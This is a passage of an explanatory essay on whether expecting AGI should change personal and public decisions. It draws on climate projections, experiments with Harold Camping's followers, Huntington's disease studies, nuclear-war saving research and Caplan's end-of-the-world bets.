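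### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a much-quoted version of this argument at an energy summit on 1 October 2024. Asked whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still meet climate goals, he replied that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he also expected AI's energy needs to overwhelm efforts to cut emissions. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* accuses him of excusing the industry's rising emissions, and notes that he funds the think tank that held the summit.

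Schmidt was probably right about the most ambitious goal, keeping warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. *1.5C Here We Come* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) cites a UN estimate from that year that fewer than four more years of emissions at the 2023 level would exceed the total compatible with that goal. Nearly three of those years have passed. The International Energy Agency (IEA) still describes a way to return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above it (Evans, *IEA*, 2026).

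Missing that goal doesn't make further effort pointless, because each extra fraction of a degree does more damage. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that the IEA expects about 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under policies already in force, and about 2.5°C if governments also carry out the policies they have firmly developed. On those projections, the additional policies would avoid about 0.4°C of warming without any help from AGI.

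IEA analysts wrote in RiEnergia that people were overstating both the risk that AI would greatly worsen climate change and the chance that AI alone would solve it.

### What happens to the climate while people wait?

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. A technology that ended all emissions in 2040 would stop the total from growing, but the earlier warming would last for centuries unless people removed the carbon or reflected some sunlight.

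Burning fuel released about 35 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2024. Fifteen years at that rate would add 525 billion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by about 0.24°C. If emissions instead fell steadily to half over the same period, they would add 394 billion tonnes, or about 0.18°C of warming. To make up for the delay, AI would have to help remove the extra 131 billion tonnes. That would cost about $13 trillion at $100 a tonne, or $2.6 trillion at $20 a tonne, a price at which waiting might save money.

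But money can't undo all climate damage. Nobody can bring back a person who died in a heatwave in 2035, and a melted ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow. The remedy could also be dangerous. Levin expects AGI to provide much better tools for fighting climate change, but he also suggests it could design super-efficient carbon-capturing algae that set off a climatic chain reaction.

New energy technology also tends to spread slowly. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, and seventy years later solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity. Cars, boilers and steelworks last many years, and their owners rarely replace them early. Down To Earth reports that electricity met 23% of the world's final energy demand in 2025, and that the IEA expects this share to reach only 29% by 2035 under stated policies.

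Even AI companies, with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, have to wait for grid connections. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that planned data centres in Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply. AGI could design better equipment and robots might install it faster, but if AGI arrives in 2032 and the world then takes fifteen years to rebuild its energy system, some emissions will continue until 2047.

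### How much could AI save, and how much does it use?

The IEA's *AI and climate change*, published in April 2025, estimates that existing AI tools, such as software that adjusts a building's heating or plans delivery routes, could prevent 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's figure of about 5% of energy-related emissions. The estimate assumes widespread adoption, and the agency warned that there was no momentum to ensure it. People might also cancel some of the savings by switching from buses and trains to self-driving cars.

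A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that AI tools could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, but that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year. The extra demand could therefore cancel the entire saving.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In April 2026 the agency forecast that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and in November it forecast 1,000. Both forecasts assume that shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections will slow construction. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the agency expects data centres' emissions to rise 70% by 2030, because AI data centres in the United States will get about 60% of their electricity from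 gas and those in China will get about half of theirs from coal.

The April report projects that data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. That is about 1% of today's global emissions from burning fuel, so Schmidt was exaggerating when he said AI's needs would swamp everything else. Existing AI can't solve the problem either, since the 1,400 million tonnes it could save is only about 4% of today's emissions. But Schmidt was betting on future inventions, and the IEA's estimate excludes breakthroughs, so it doesn't show that AGI would fail, only that his case depends almost entirely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

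Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. AGI might at least supply those skills, but it could do less about old equipment that computers can't control.

### Is a dollar better spent later?

Levin applies the argument to personal choices. He thinks people should be mindful of the environment but shouldn't anguish over every plastic straw, because a dollar's worth of happiness given up in ten years will do far more good than one given up today. Some of his examples, such as risking heatstroke to avoid bottled water, would be bad choices even without AGI. It is harder to judge sacrifices that prevent substantial emissions, such as giving up a return flight between London and New York, which emits roughly a tonne of CO2 per passenger.

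Suppose a traveller can prevent that tonne now or pay someone to remove it in 2040. Removal will cost $20 if AI makes it cheap and $200 if it doesn't. Until then the tonne does $3 of damage a year, and money grows at 3% a year after inflation. All these numbers are invented. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of cheap removal, she should expect to pay:

0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $200 = $92

She would need to set aside about $61 today to cover that. The damage before 2040 adds $34 in today's money, so waiting costs $95 in total. She should prevent the tonne now if she can do so for less than $95, including the value she puts on her own inconvenience.

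| Chance of cheap removal by 2040 | Prevent the tonne now if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | $142 |
| 60% | $95 |
| 90% | $59 |

Levin is therefore right that expecting better technology weakens the case for expensive sacrifices. But even someone who is 90% sure the technology will come should make the cheap ones. The calculation also assumes that she sets the money aside. If she takes the flight and spends the $61 on something else, the tonne stays in the air. Levin also advises younger people to spend rather than save, so a reader who follows both pieces of advice may have nothing left for the later payment.

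Some people also worry about the energy their chatbots use. According to the IEA, a simple text question typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. Generating a video or giving an AI agent a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times more. Asking fewer simple questions would do almost nothing to cut a person's emissions.

### Does the promise of a remedy weaken support for prevention?

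The closest evidence comes from research on carbon removal, which takes CO2 out of the air, and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that the promise of either technology will reduce support for cutting emissions, an effect researchers call moral hazard or mitigation deterrence.

Simply telling people about these technologies usually has little effect on their support for climate action. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) describes an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages that mentioned either technology mostly left people as willing to support a large American environmental charity as ordinary climate messages did. In another experiment, 2,284 Americans could donate to climate charities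 and click on links to petitions. Reading about solar geoengineering made no significant difference to what they did.

Learning about solar geoengineering may even make some people keener to cut emissions. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, found that Americans who received information about it were more likely to support a carbon tax, possibly because people take climate change more seriously when they learn that scientists are considering spraying acid into the atmosphere. However, the main analysis adjusted for answers people gave after receiving the information, which can bias the result. A survey of 2,509 Americans in April 2024 avoided that problem and found no average effect on support for eight climate policies, though the information did make people less confident that technology could solve global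 warming without large emission cuts.

How a technology is described seems to matter more. In an earlier American experiment, a highly optimistic description suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more" reduced support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate one did not. A claim that AGI will fix the climate is closer to the optimistic description. The effect may also depend on the listener. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) found that Britons who were sceptical about climate change, or who cared more about things such as wealth and power, were more likely to agree that geoengineering would make them less motivated to change their own behaviour.

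These experiments measure what people do or say shortly after reading a message, often about something new to them. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues note in *Perceptions and communication* (2026) that few people know much about carbon removal. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to a promise they hear every week for ten years, and even weaker evidence of how governments and companies, which decide whether to build power stations, would respond. Wagner said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. An oil or AI company has more to gain than an ordinary voter from the idea that a future technology will clean up its emissions.

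Politicians often say that the world needs both carbon removal and emission cuts. Markusson et al. argue in *Beyond 'doing both'* that this message does little to prevent delays in cutting emissions unless politicians also explain that removal can play only a relatively minor part. A minister who promises both AI and emission cuts could similarly say how many tonnes of reductions she expects from each, and by when.

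She would also need a plan in case the technology disappointed. Some scientists once hoped that adding iron to the ocean would feed algae, which would absorb carbon. More than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether this worked and raised concerns about side effects, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*. A country that had put off cutting emissions because it was counting on the iron would have had neither the cuts nor a proven way to absorb the carbon.

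### Pandemics may get worse before they get better

AI adds only a little to climate change, but it could greatly increase the risk of a pandemic, possibly before it supplies a remedy. Knowledge that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help someone else design a virus. Levin thinks AI models of the GPT-5 generation are extremely unlikely to be able to design an extinction-level virus from scratch, but that AGI could be far more dangerous.

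The attacker might need only one laboratory and one success, while defenders would have to make and deliver vaccines for billions of people. More than 1.5 million people had died of Covid by the time American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine. The vaccine had taken only days to design, so a better AI could have made it available much sooner only by speeding up the trials and manufacturing.

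Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is normally 2% a year, and that AI doubles it for ten years and then makes pandemics easy to stop. A stockpile of masks that lasts ten years becomes more valuable, because the chance of needing it in that time rises from 18% to 34%. A building standard that takes twenty years to bring cleaner air to most offices becomes less valuable, because much of its benefit would come after the danger had passed. If AI never makes pandemics easy to stop and the higher risk continues, both the stockpile and the standard are worth more than before.

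Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has reason to put the quickest preparations first, such as storing masks, testing sewage for new viruses and checking who orders synthetic DNA. All three would also help against a pandemic unrelated to AI.

### When is waiting reasonable?

Waiting for AI has sometimes been the right choice. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a library at Herculaneum and turned its papyrus scrolls to charcoal. People later destroyed many of the scrolls by trying to open them. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from a still-rolled scroll. The delay did the scroll little harm, while opening it early could have ruined it. Its keepers could still have tried the old methods if the new one had failed.

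A public precaution can wait under similar conditions. The harm must grow slowly or be reversible, and the remedy must be likely to arrive and spread before that changes. People must also still be able to act if the remedy doesn't come, which usually means keeping the necessary money and skills. A country can store nuclear waste in guarded casks for a few decades while engineers look for a better way to dispose of it, provided it inspects the casks and saves enough to bury the waste by existing methods.

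Most climate policy doesn't meet these conditions, because every year of emissions adds to the warming, but some expensive parts come closer. A government that expects AGI by 2035 could reasonably put off replacing a cement works that has twenty years of use left, if the only clean alternative costs several hundred dollars per tonne of CO2 it prevents. It would have a much weaker case for approving a new coal plant, whose owners will want to run it until the 2060s.

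## Do people who expect AGI or catastrophe behave differently?

Most of the direct evidence on how people who expect AGI actually behave comes from volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Economists have better evidence about people who expected to die from causes other than AGI, including followers of a preacher who gave a date for the end of the world.

### What AI workers say they have changed

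*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, describes two leaders of AI safety organisations who see little point in saving for retirement. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts nothing into a 401(k) because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects machines to have taken over all work by the time he could draw the money, if anyone is still alive. Soares's reason is the cut-off effect, and Hendrycks adds the replacement effect.

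At a London party in the summer of 2022, a researcher who worked on making AI systems do what people intend told another guest that nobody at his workplace made more than the minimum pension contributions, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need a pension. The guest spent the next few weeks wondering whether to cut his own contributions.

When he published the story, several readers replied that they still paid into their pensions. One Australian reader, who had just seen Google announce its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI announce its video generator Sora, regretted every dollar they had paid in. Their median date for AGI had moved only a little, but they now thought AGI was less likely to arrive very late, which is the part of the forecast that matters for a pension.

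Other people changed their lives. Within a few months, one forum user came to expect AGI about twenty years sooner, which felt like receiving a terminal diagnosis. The user sought counselling, found that antidepressants helped, threw more parties for loved ones and moved into a career in AI, but kept saving for retirement. A doctoral student in London, whose colleagues dismissed the danger from AI as science fiction, left his course and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

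Many people report almost no change. In *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) asked forum readers whether they believed that they and everyone they loved might die soon, and whether they lived accordingly. Of the three people who replied, one used the prospect of AGI to decide how to help others but otherwise tried to stay sane and get through each day. Another, a university teacher, said he would carry on as always because he loved his family and his job, though he noted his parents had four houses in a Swedish forest. The third thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years.

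Some people who expect AGI soon find this calm puzzling. In late 2025 or soon after, one commenter replied to a researcher who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by July 2030, and a 50% chance by January 2034. The commenter considered writing a post about why so few people were frantic, given such forecasts, and suspected that others also felt emotionally detached from what they expected, or sensibly planned to deal with the problem when it came.

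### How the stories mislead

The London pension story comes from a party guest who heard it from the researcher, who had heard it from colleagues. The guest calls his own memory "so so". Even if the story is accurate, it may show little about how beliefs about AI affect pension saving, because British employers enrol most workers in a pension automatically and many workers never raise their contributions above the minimum. A useful test would compare the researcher's colleagues with people of the same age and pay who had never worried about AGI.

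People who have changed their behaviour are also more likely to write about it than people who haven't. Suppose that 1,000 forum users expect AGI soon and 50 of them have stopped saving. If half of those 50 write about it, but only 2% of the other 950 write that they still save, readers will see 25 posts from people who stopped and 19 from people who didn't. More than half of the posts will describe a change that only 5% of the users made. Journalists are similarly tempted to feature people who have stopped saving, because they make a better opening for an article than people who still save.

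AI safety workers are an especially unrepresentative sample because many of them took their jobs out of fear of AI. Anyone who studies them will find people who changed their lives, and will miss people with the same fear who stayed in other jobs, such as accounting.

People who attend the same events can hold very different beliefs about AGI. In June 2023 about 70 people came to a discussion of AI governance in East London, and the host asked them to stick notes on a graph showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The largest group of notes was around a 25% chance of catastrophe and AGI in about 20 years. The second largest was around 75% and seven years. In the two-period model of saving, if only a catastrophe would make savings useless, people in the first group should still save 86% of the normal amount and people in the second group 40%.

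### What surveys can add

Surveys of the general public avoid some of these problems. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that 33.9% of respondents in a Swedish survey expected uncontrollable superintelligent AI to emerge, and 38.7% expected AI to harm democracy. The largest group, about 47% of respondents, was mostly optimistic. Its members had a 96% probability of expecting medical advances from AI and an 11% probability of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence.

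If a third of Swedes expect uncontrollable superintelligence, the belief extends beyond a few forums. But these percentages don't show when those people expect it, or whether they save less or postpone having children.

In the Gallup and Lumina poll, which comes closer to measuring behaviour, some American students said they had changed their programme of study because of AI. But they may have been thinking about chatbots that write computer code rather than AGI, and some would have changed anyway. Before ChatGPT existed, about 30% of American undergraduates who had chosen a main subject switched to another within three years.

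Researchers could get better evidence by following the same people over time and checking whether their saving changes when their forecasts do. They could also show a forecast of earlier AGI to people chosen at random, then compare their bank accounts with everyone else's. Some economists have done nearly as good studies of other catastrophes.

### Five dollars before the end of the world

Harold Camping, president of the American Christian network Family Radio, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, when God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer until he destroyed creation on 21 October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the prediction. If Camping was right, money would be worthless to everyone after 21 May. Levin makes the same kind of argument for the Italian holiday.

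In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether Camping's followers really believed his prediction. On two Sundays that May, they set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people $5 immediately or a larger sum in four weeks. Participants were given a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day.

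The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If her choices counted, the researchers drew a ball from the bag. If she had circled the amount on it, she received a cheque for that sum, dated four weeks later. Otherwise she received a $5 cheque dated that day. She had no reason to misrepresent her preferences, because her circles could not change which ball they drew.

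For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe that Judgment Day is coming, but they say nobody can know the date. Half of the 29 Adventists would accept $7 or less in four weeks instead of $5 immediately. Of the 23 Family Radio members, 22 turned down every sum below $500, and the other wanted $200.

The researchers estimated how strongly the followers believed from a simple equation:

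5 = d × p × v

Here v is the smallest later payment a person would accept, p is the chance she gives to the world continuing, and d measures ordinary impatience. The typical Adventist wanted $7, so d is 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. For a follower who held out for $500:

p = 5 ÷ (0.71 × 500) ≈ 0.014

She therefore gave the Rapture at least a 98.6% chance. This assumes she was as patient as the Adventists and neither sought nor avoided risk. In the questionnaire, most followers said they were completely certain.

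Someone who would accept any sum above $5 could expect about $79 when a ball was drawn, so this belief cost a follower who insisted on $5 about $74 on average. The choices had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and a 6% chance for others. If people partly choose what to believe, as the researchers' theory suggests, a few followers might have wavered at 50%, when their belief was more likely to lose them money. They didn't, but 23 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

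The sample was not representative of Family Radio's listeners. People who attend a preacher's own Bible study are probably keener than those who only hear him on the radio. But about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. Some people refused because taking part seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, and they may have been the strictest believers.

Several participants also told the researchers they were making larger decisions because of the date. News reports described followers emptying their bank accounts or winding down businesses. Augenblick and colleagues trusted the experiment more than such stories because participants chose privately, so they could not use their choices to impress anyone.

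### A belief without a date

The Adventists are a better comparison for most people who expect AGI. On average they gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come within their lifetimes, yet they treated money much as other people do in such experiments. These are consistent, because if the risk is steady and adds up to 40% over 40 years, it is about 0.1% over any four weeks. An Adventist who took that risk fully into account would want only about half a cent more for waiting four weeks to get $5 than one who ignored it.

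The same experiment would fail to detect nearly anyone who worries about AI. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years, with the risk spread evenly. That risk should make her want only about one extra cent for waiting four weeks. The researchers would have to offer much longer waits to learn anything from her choice. She should want an extra 95 cents for waiting five years and an extra $5 for waiting twenty, on top of whatever she would ask for out of ordinary impatience.

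The Adventists' own history suggests dates make a difference. Their church grew out of the Millerites, who expected Judgment Day in 1843 and reportedly made very costly financial decisions as it approached. When the year passed without it, some of them chose new dates, while those who became Adventists decided that setting dates was a mistake. But Camping's followers differed from the Adventists in their confidence as well as in having a date, and the experiment can't separate the two. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster on a particular date might behave quite normally the day before.

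When Camping's prediction failed, his followers revised the date. Within hours, members of an online forum proposed midnight in Jerusalem, and when that passed, they added an hour for daylight saving time. On 23 May Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Someone whose forecast for AGI spans many years has no single day on which she must decide whether she was wrong, so her behaviour is more likely to change gradually.

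People can act faster when a danger is nearer. In early 2020 a man in London who read rationality forums bought crates of tinned soup because other users had suggested stocking up. His housemates rolled their eyes. The danger was weeks away, and if he was wrong, he could still eat the soup. One case proves little, but it illustrates how much easier it is to act on a forecast when the precaution is cheap and the wait is short.

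### What people do when they learn they will die early

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys a person's ability to move and think. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and most patients die 15 to 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, regardless of the child's talents or the family's income, so the disease provides a natural experiment on the effects of life expectancy.

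In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people with and without the Huntington disease mutation who had started with the same risk of carrying it. Carriers completed less education and less job training. The economists estimated that the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, which means that a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with about 10% lower attendance. In an earlier version of the paper, the elasticity for completing college was 0.40. Carriers also invested less in their long-term health, smoking more and getting screened for cancer less often.

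These results are the best evidence that people respond to the cut-off effect. However, early symptoms can make it harder to concentrate, so the illness itself may account for part of the difference in education.

If people responded to AI in the same way, how large would the change be? Suppose an 18-year-old expects to live another 60 years and then learns of a 15% risk of AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the next 30. If the catastrophe comes, she will lose 45 years on average:

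0.15 × 45 = 6.75 years

That is about 11% of the life she has left. In a group where 60% would normally go to college, an elasticity of 1.0 would lower the figure to about 53%, and an elasticity of 0.40 to about 57%. A survey of several thousand people could detect a drop that size, but nobody would notice it among a dozen friends. The actual drop may be even smaller, since the estimate comes from people with a disease that shortens life far more.

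NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), which summarizes another paper by the same three researchers, reports that untested people who might have the mutation made decisions such as when to retire as if they were healthy, while people with confirmed disease acted quite differently. It also reports that many people at risk decline the test, even though it is highly accurate and relatively cheap, and put their chance of having the disease much lower than it really is.

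Most people who expect AGI are closer to the untested group, because they face a serious possibility rather than a diagnosis. A 50% risk should still change some plans, but the Huntington's research suggests that many people won't change them until they are nearly certain. The comparison is imperfect because the untested people told researchers that their risk was low, so they were acting on what they said they believed. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of killing her and changes nothing has not lowered her stated estimate.

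### Did fear of nuclear war make people save less?

Fear of nuclear war resembles fear of AI more closely, because both concern a new technology that could kill many people at once, at an unknown date. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that postwar Americans saved less when they felt more threatened, because they expected to have less time to enjoy the money.

Slemrod added a measure of the threat of nuclear war to a standard statistical model of saving. One measure was the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors move its hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. Every version of the model showed a large and statistically significant effect on private saving, although Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive.

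His caution was justified because the editors moved the clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, and taxes, inflation, pensions and share prices also changed over those years. A few coincidences could produce a convincing pattern. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, improved on this by adding polls of public expectations. They found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993, but their data still came from only one country.

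Comparing individuals avoids that problem. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less in future than they were already saving. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for many differences in people's circumstances and psychology.

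This is the closest evidence to the kind needed for AI, because it links each person's fear to their own finances. It doesn't prove that fear caused people to save less. Someone with a gloomy temperament or an insecure job might both expect war and struggle to save, and survey questions can't capture all such differences.

People's stated probabilities of war were also rather inconsistent. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, but by 1989 only 29% did. Yet other research from the early 1980s suggested that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. In local surveys, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third, and people in Chicago put it at about a half. Some respondents may have imagined a world war they would survive, or used "50%" to mean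 that they had no idea.

Suppose a woman among the frightened 52% in 1983 put the chance of a world war at 50% and thought such a war had a 50% chance of killing her or making her savings worthless. By her estimate, she had a 75% chance of being able to use the money. The two-period model implies that she should have saved 86% of the normal amount, the same as the largest group at the East London event. Economists might find a reduction of that size in a good survey, but her neighbours would not have noticed it, because she would still have been paying into her pension.

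Other influences on saving can easily hide such an effect. The fear faded after the Cold War ended, but Americans' personal saving rate roughly halved between the early 1990s and 2000. Rising share prices had made many households feel rich enough to save less. An effect of expectations about AI will be hard to find in today's national saving figures for the same reason, since excitement about AI also moves share prices.

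### Dying alone and dying together

A woman with Huntington's disease may have little reason to save for her own old age, but she can still leave money to her children or pay off the mortgage for her husband. An AI catastrophe would kill heirs too, so someone who fears one has more reason to spend her savings than a woman with Huntington's who has the same life expectancy.

Other people's behaviour, however, may discourage someone who fears AI from changing her plans. A carrier's doctor and family accept her test result and can help her plan for a shorter life. Someone who fears AI usually lives among people who are still paying into pensions and applying to universities. If she stops, she has to explain herself to a husband who may think she is wrong. Camping's followers acted on a belief that nearly everyone around them rejected, but they were almost completely certain of it, and they didn't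 need anyone's agreement to take $5.

Unlike a carrier, who can't change her genes, someone who fears AI can also try to prevent the shared disaster by changing jobs, giving money to research or campaigning for regulation. The forum user who felt as though they had received a terminal diagnosis donated only to efforts to prevent such catastrophes. A study that measured only retirement saving would have missed this change in behaviour.

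AGI also differs from nuclear war and Huntington's disease because it might make life much better. Some people will save less because they expect abundance, while others will follow Todd and save more. If people who expect AGI all started out saving the same amount, and half then cut their saving by a fifth while the other half raised theirs by a fifth, a survey would show no change in the average. Researchers would find these opposite effects only if they also asked people what they thought AGI would do to their lives.

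## Does ordinary behaviour show that a belief in AGI is insincere?

*You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account of a festival panel on AI. A computer science professor on the panel said there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that the professor's beliefs had no effect on how he lived.

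Bloom's question is a form of the sincerity challenge, which runs like this:

1. If you believed that AI was about to transform or destroy the world, you would do X.
2. You don't do X.
3. So you don't believe it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is often doubtful. Critics have proposed that believers should stop paying into pensions, borrow heavily, bet on the end of the world, bet against the stock market or even turn to violence.

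The challenge relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. A choice depends on both wants and beliefs, so inferring one requires an assumption about the other. A man without flood insurance may think a flood unlikely, or he may not much mind losing what a flood would destroy. The experiment with Harold Camping's followers reduced this problem by offering them and the Adventists the same simple choice about money.

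### Insincere, inconsistent or wrong?

Saving for a pension might show that a forecaster who expects AGI soon is insincere or inconsistent, but it can't show that her forecast is false. Similarly, a doctor who smokes but tells patients that smoking kills may be insincere, if she doesn't believe it, or inconsistent, if she does, but smoking is just as dangerous either way.

A forecaster's behaviour matters to someone who accepted her AGI forecast only because she seemed frightened. If she isn't frightened, he has lost his reason to believe it, but he can still look at evidence that doesn't depend on her, such as tests of what AI systems can do.

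In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that people who worry about AI don't insure themselves against a market crash because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". Even if he is right about their intuitions, those intuitions could be wrong about AI. Most Londoners carried on as normal in February 2020, and their calm was no evidence of how dangerous the virus was.

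### Does the action follow from the belief?

Bloom's question was a good one to ask that particular professor, because in the two-period model of saving, someone with a 1% chance of needing his savings should put away only about 2% of the normal amount. But someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance should still save 95% of the normal amount, so her paying into a pension is almost no evidence that her belief is insincere.

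A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a person who is 95% sure of doom should plan for the other 5%, in which she will want her retirement savings. In the same model, this justifies saving only about a tenth of the normal amount, so it doesn't explain why she would save as much as everyone else.

Critics can also misread what a forecast implies. One blogger gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader replied that he should therefore accept a bet at three to one that employment in those fields would be collapsing by the end of that year. But the blogger had separately given only a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do those jobs to doing half of them in less than three years. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of both is:

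0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

He could therefore refuse the reader's bet and still believe everything he had written.

Even when an action follows from a belief, people may fail to take it. Few American smokers who try to quit succeed, but people don't usually conclude that the rest were lying about wanting to. Similarly, a worker who expects AGI soon may never have reconsidered the pension her employer enrolled her in ten years ago.

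*You can't really bet on doom* explains ordinary behaviour mainly by social norms. There is a familiar plan for an ordinary future, with university, a job, a house and a pension, but none for a catastrophe. Campaigners also need to look respectable. If an activist told a minister that she had spent her pension on a bunker full of tinned food and weapons, he would probably stop listening. This reasonably explains why people avoid conspicuous changes, but not why they would avoid changes that others wouldn't see, such as to a pension.

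### How can anyone bet on the end of the world?

In an ordinary bet the loser pays after the result is known, so someone who bets on extinction can never collect. The economist Bryan Caplan, who bets against extinction, avoids this by paying first. If the world ends, the pessimist has had extra money to spend, and if it doesn't, she pays him back with interest.

Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human aims has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would win even after a disaster that killed almost everyone.

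The money doubles in about 13 years, which gives the yearly rate:

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the $200 would cost him about $155 in 2017 money. He would then expect to gain only if he thought there was more than a 35% chance he wouldn't have to pay. But if his alternative was a credit card charging 15% above inflation, the bet was a cheap loan even if he expected the world to survive. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

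Yudkowsky also wrote in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival, half-jokingly hoping that Caplan would keep winning. Another reader objected that such small sums couldn't signal sincerity.

A third commenter described an earlier bet about the danger of AI, not its timing. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI that didn't share human aims and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to gain from the bet only if he thought the chance of both happening was below 1%.

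Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else accepted his terms until 2026. He then paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in January 2030. Colbourn had put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrived. The money doubles in less than four years, so the yearly interest rate is above 19% after inflation. Someone who could borrow at 2% above inflation would need to put the chance of the world ending by then at about 46% or more to accept.

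Colbourn had already made a larger bet, with a deadline at the end of 2027. The other party gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. This answers the objection that people have little use for money just before the world ends, because campaigners can spend it on trying to prevent that. Borrowing costs vary widely, and one commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* said they could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Someone who accepts such a bet also needs a partner who trusts her to pay years later.

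### Should believers borrow as much as they can?

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much they should borrow. Suppose a woman has no savings and expects to earn the same in the next four years as in the four after that. The world either ends between the two periods or survives, in which case she repays the loan out of her later pay. Her utility is logarithmic, as in the two-period model of saving. The table shows how much she should borrow, as a share of four years' pay.

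| Chance that the world ends | If she must repay double | If she pays 2% a year above inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nothing | 13% |
| 60% | 7% | 37% |
| 90% | 36% | 75% |

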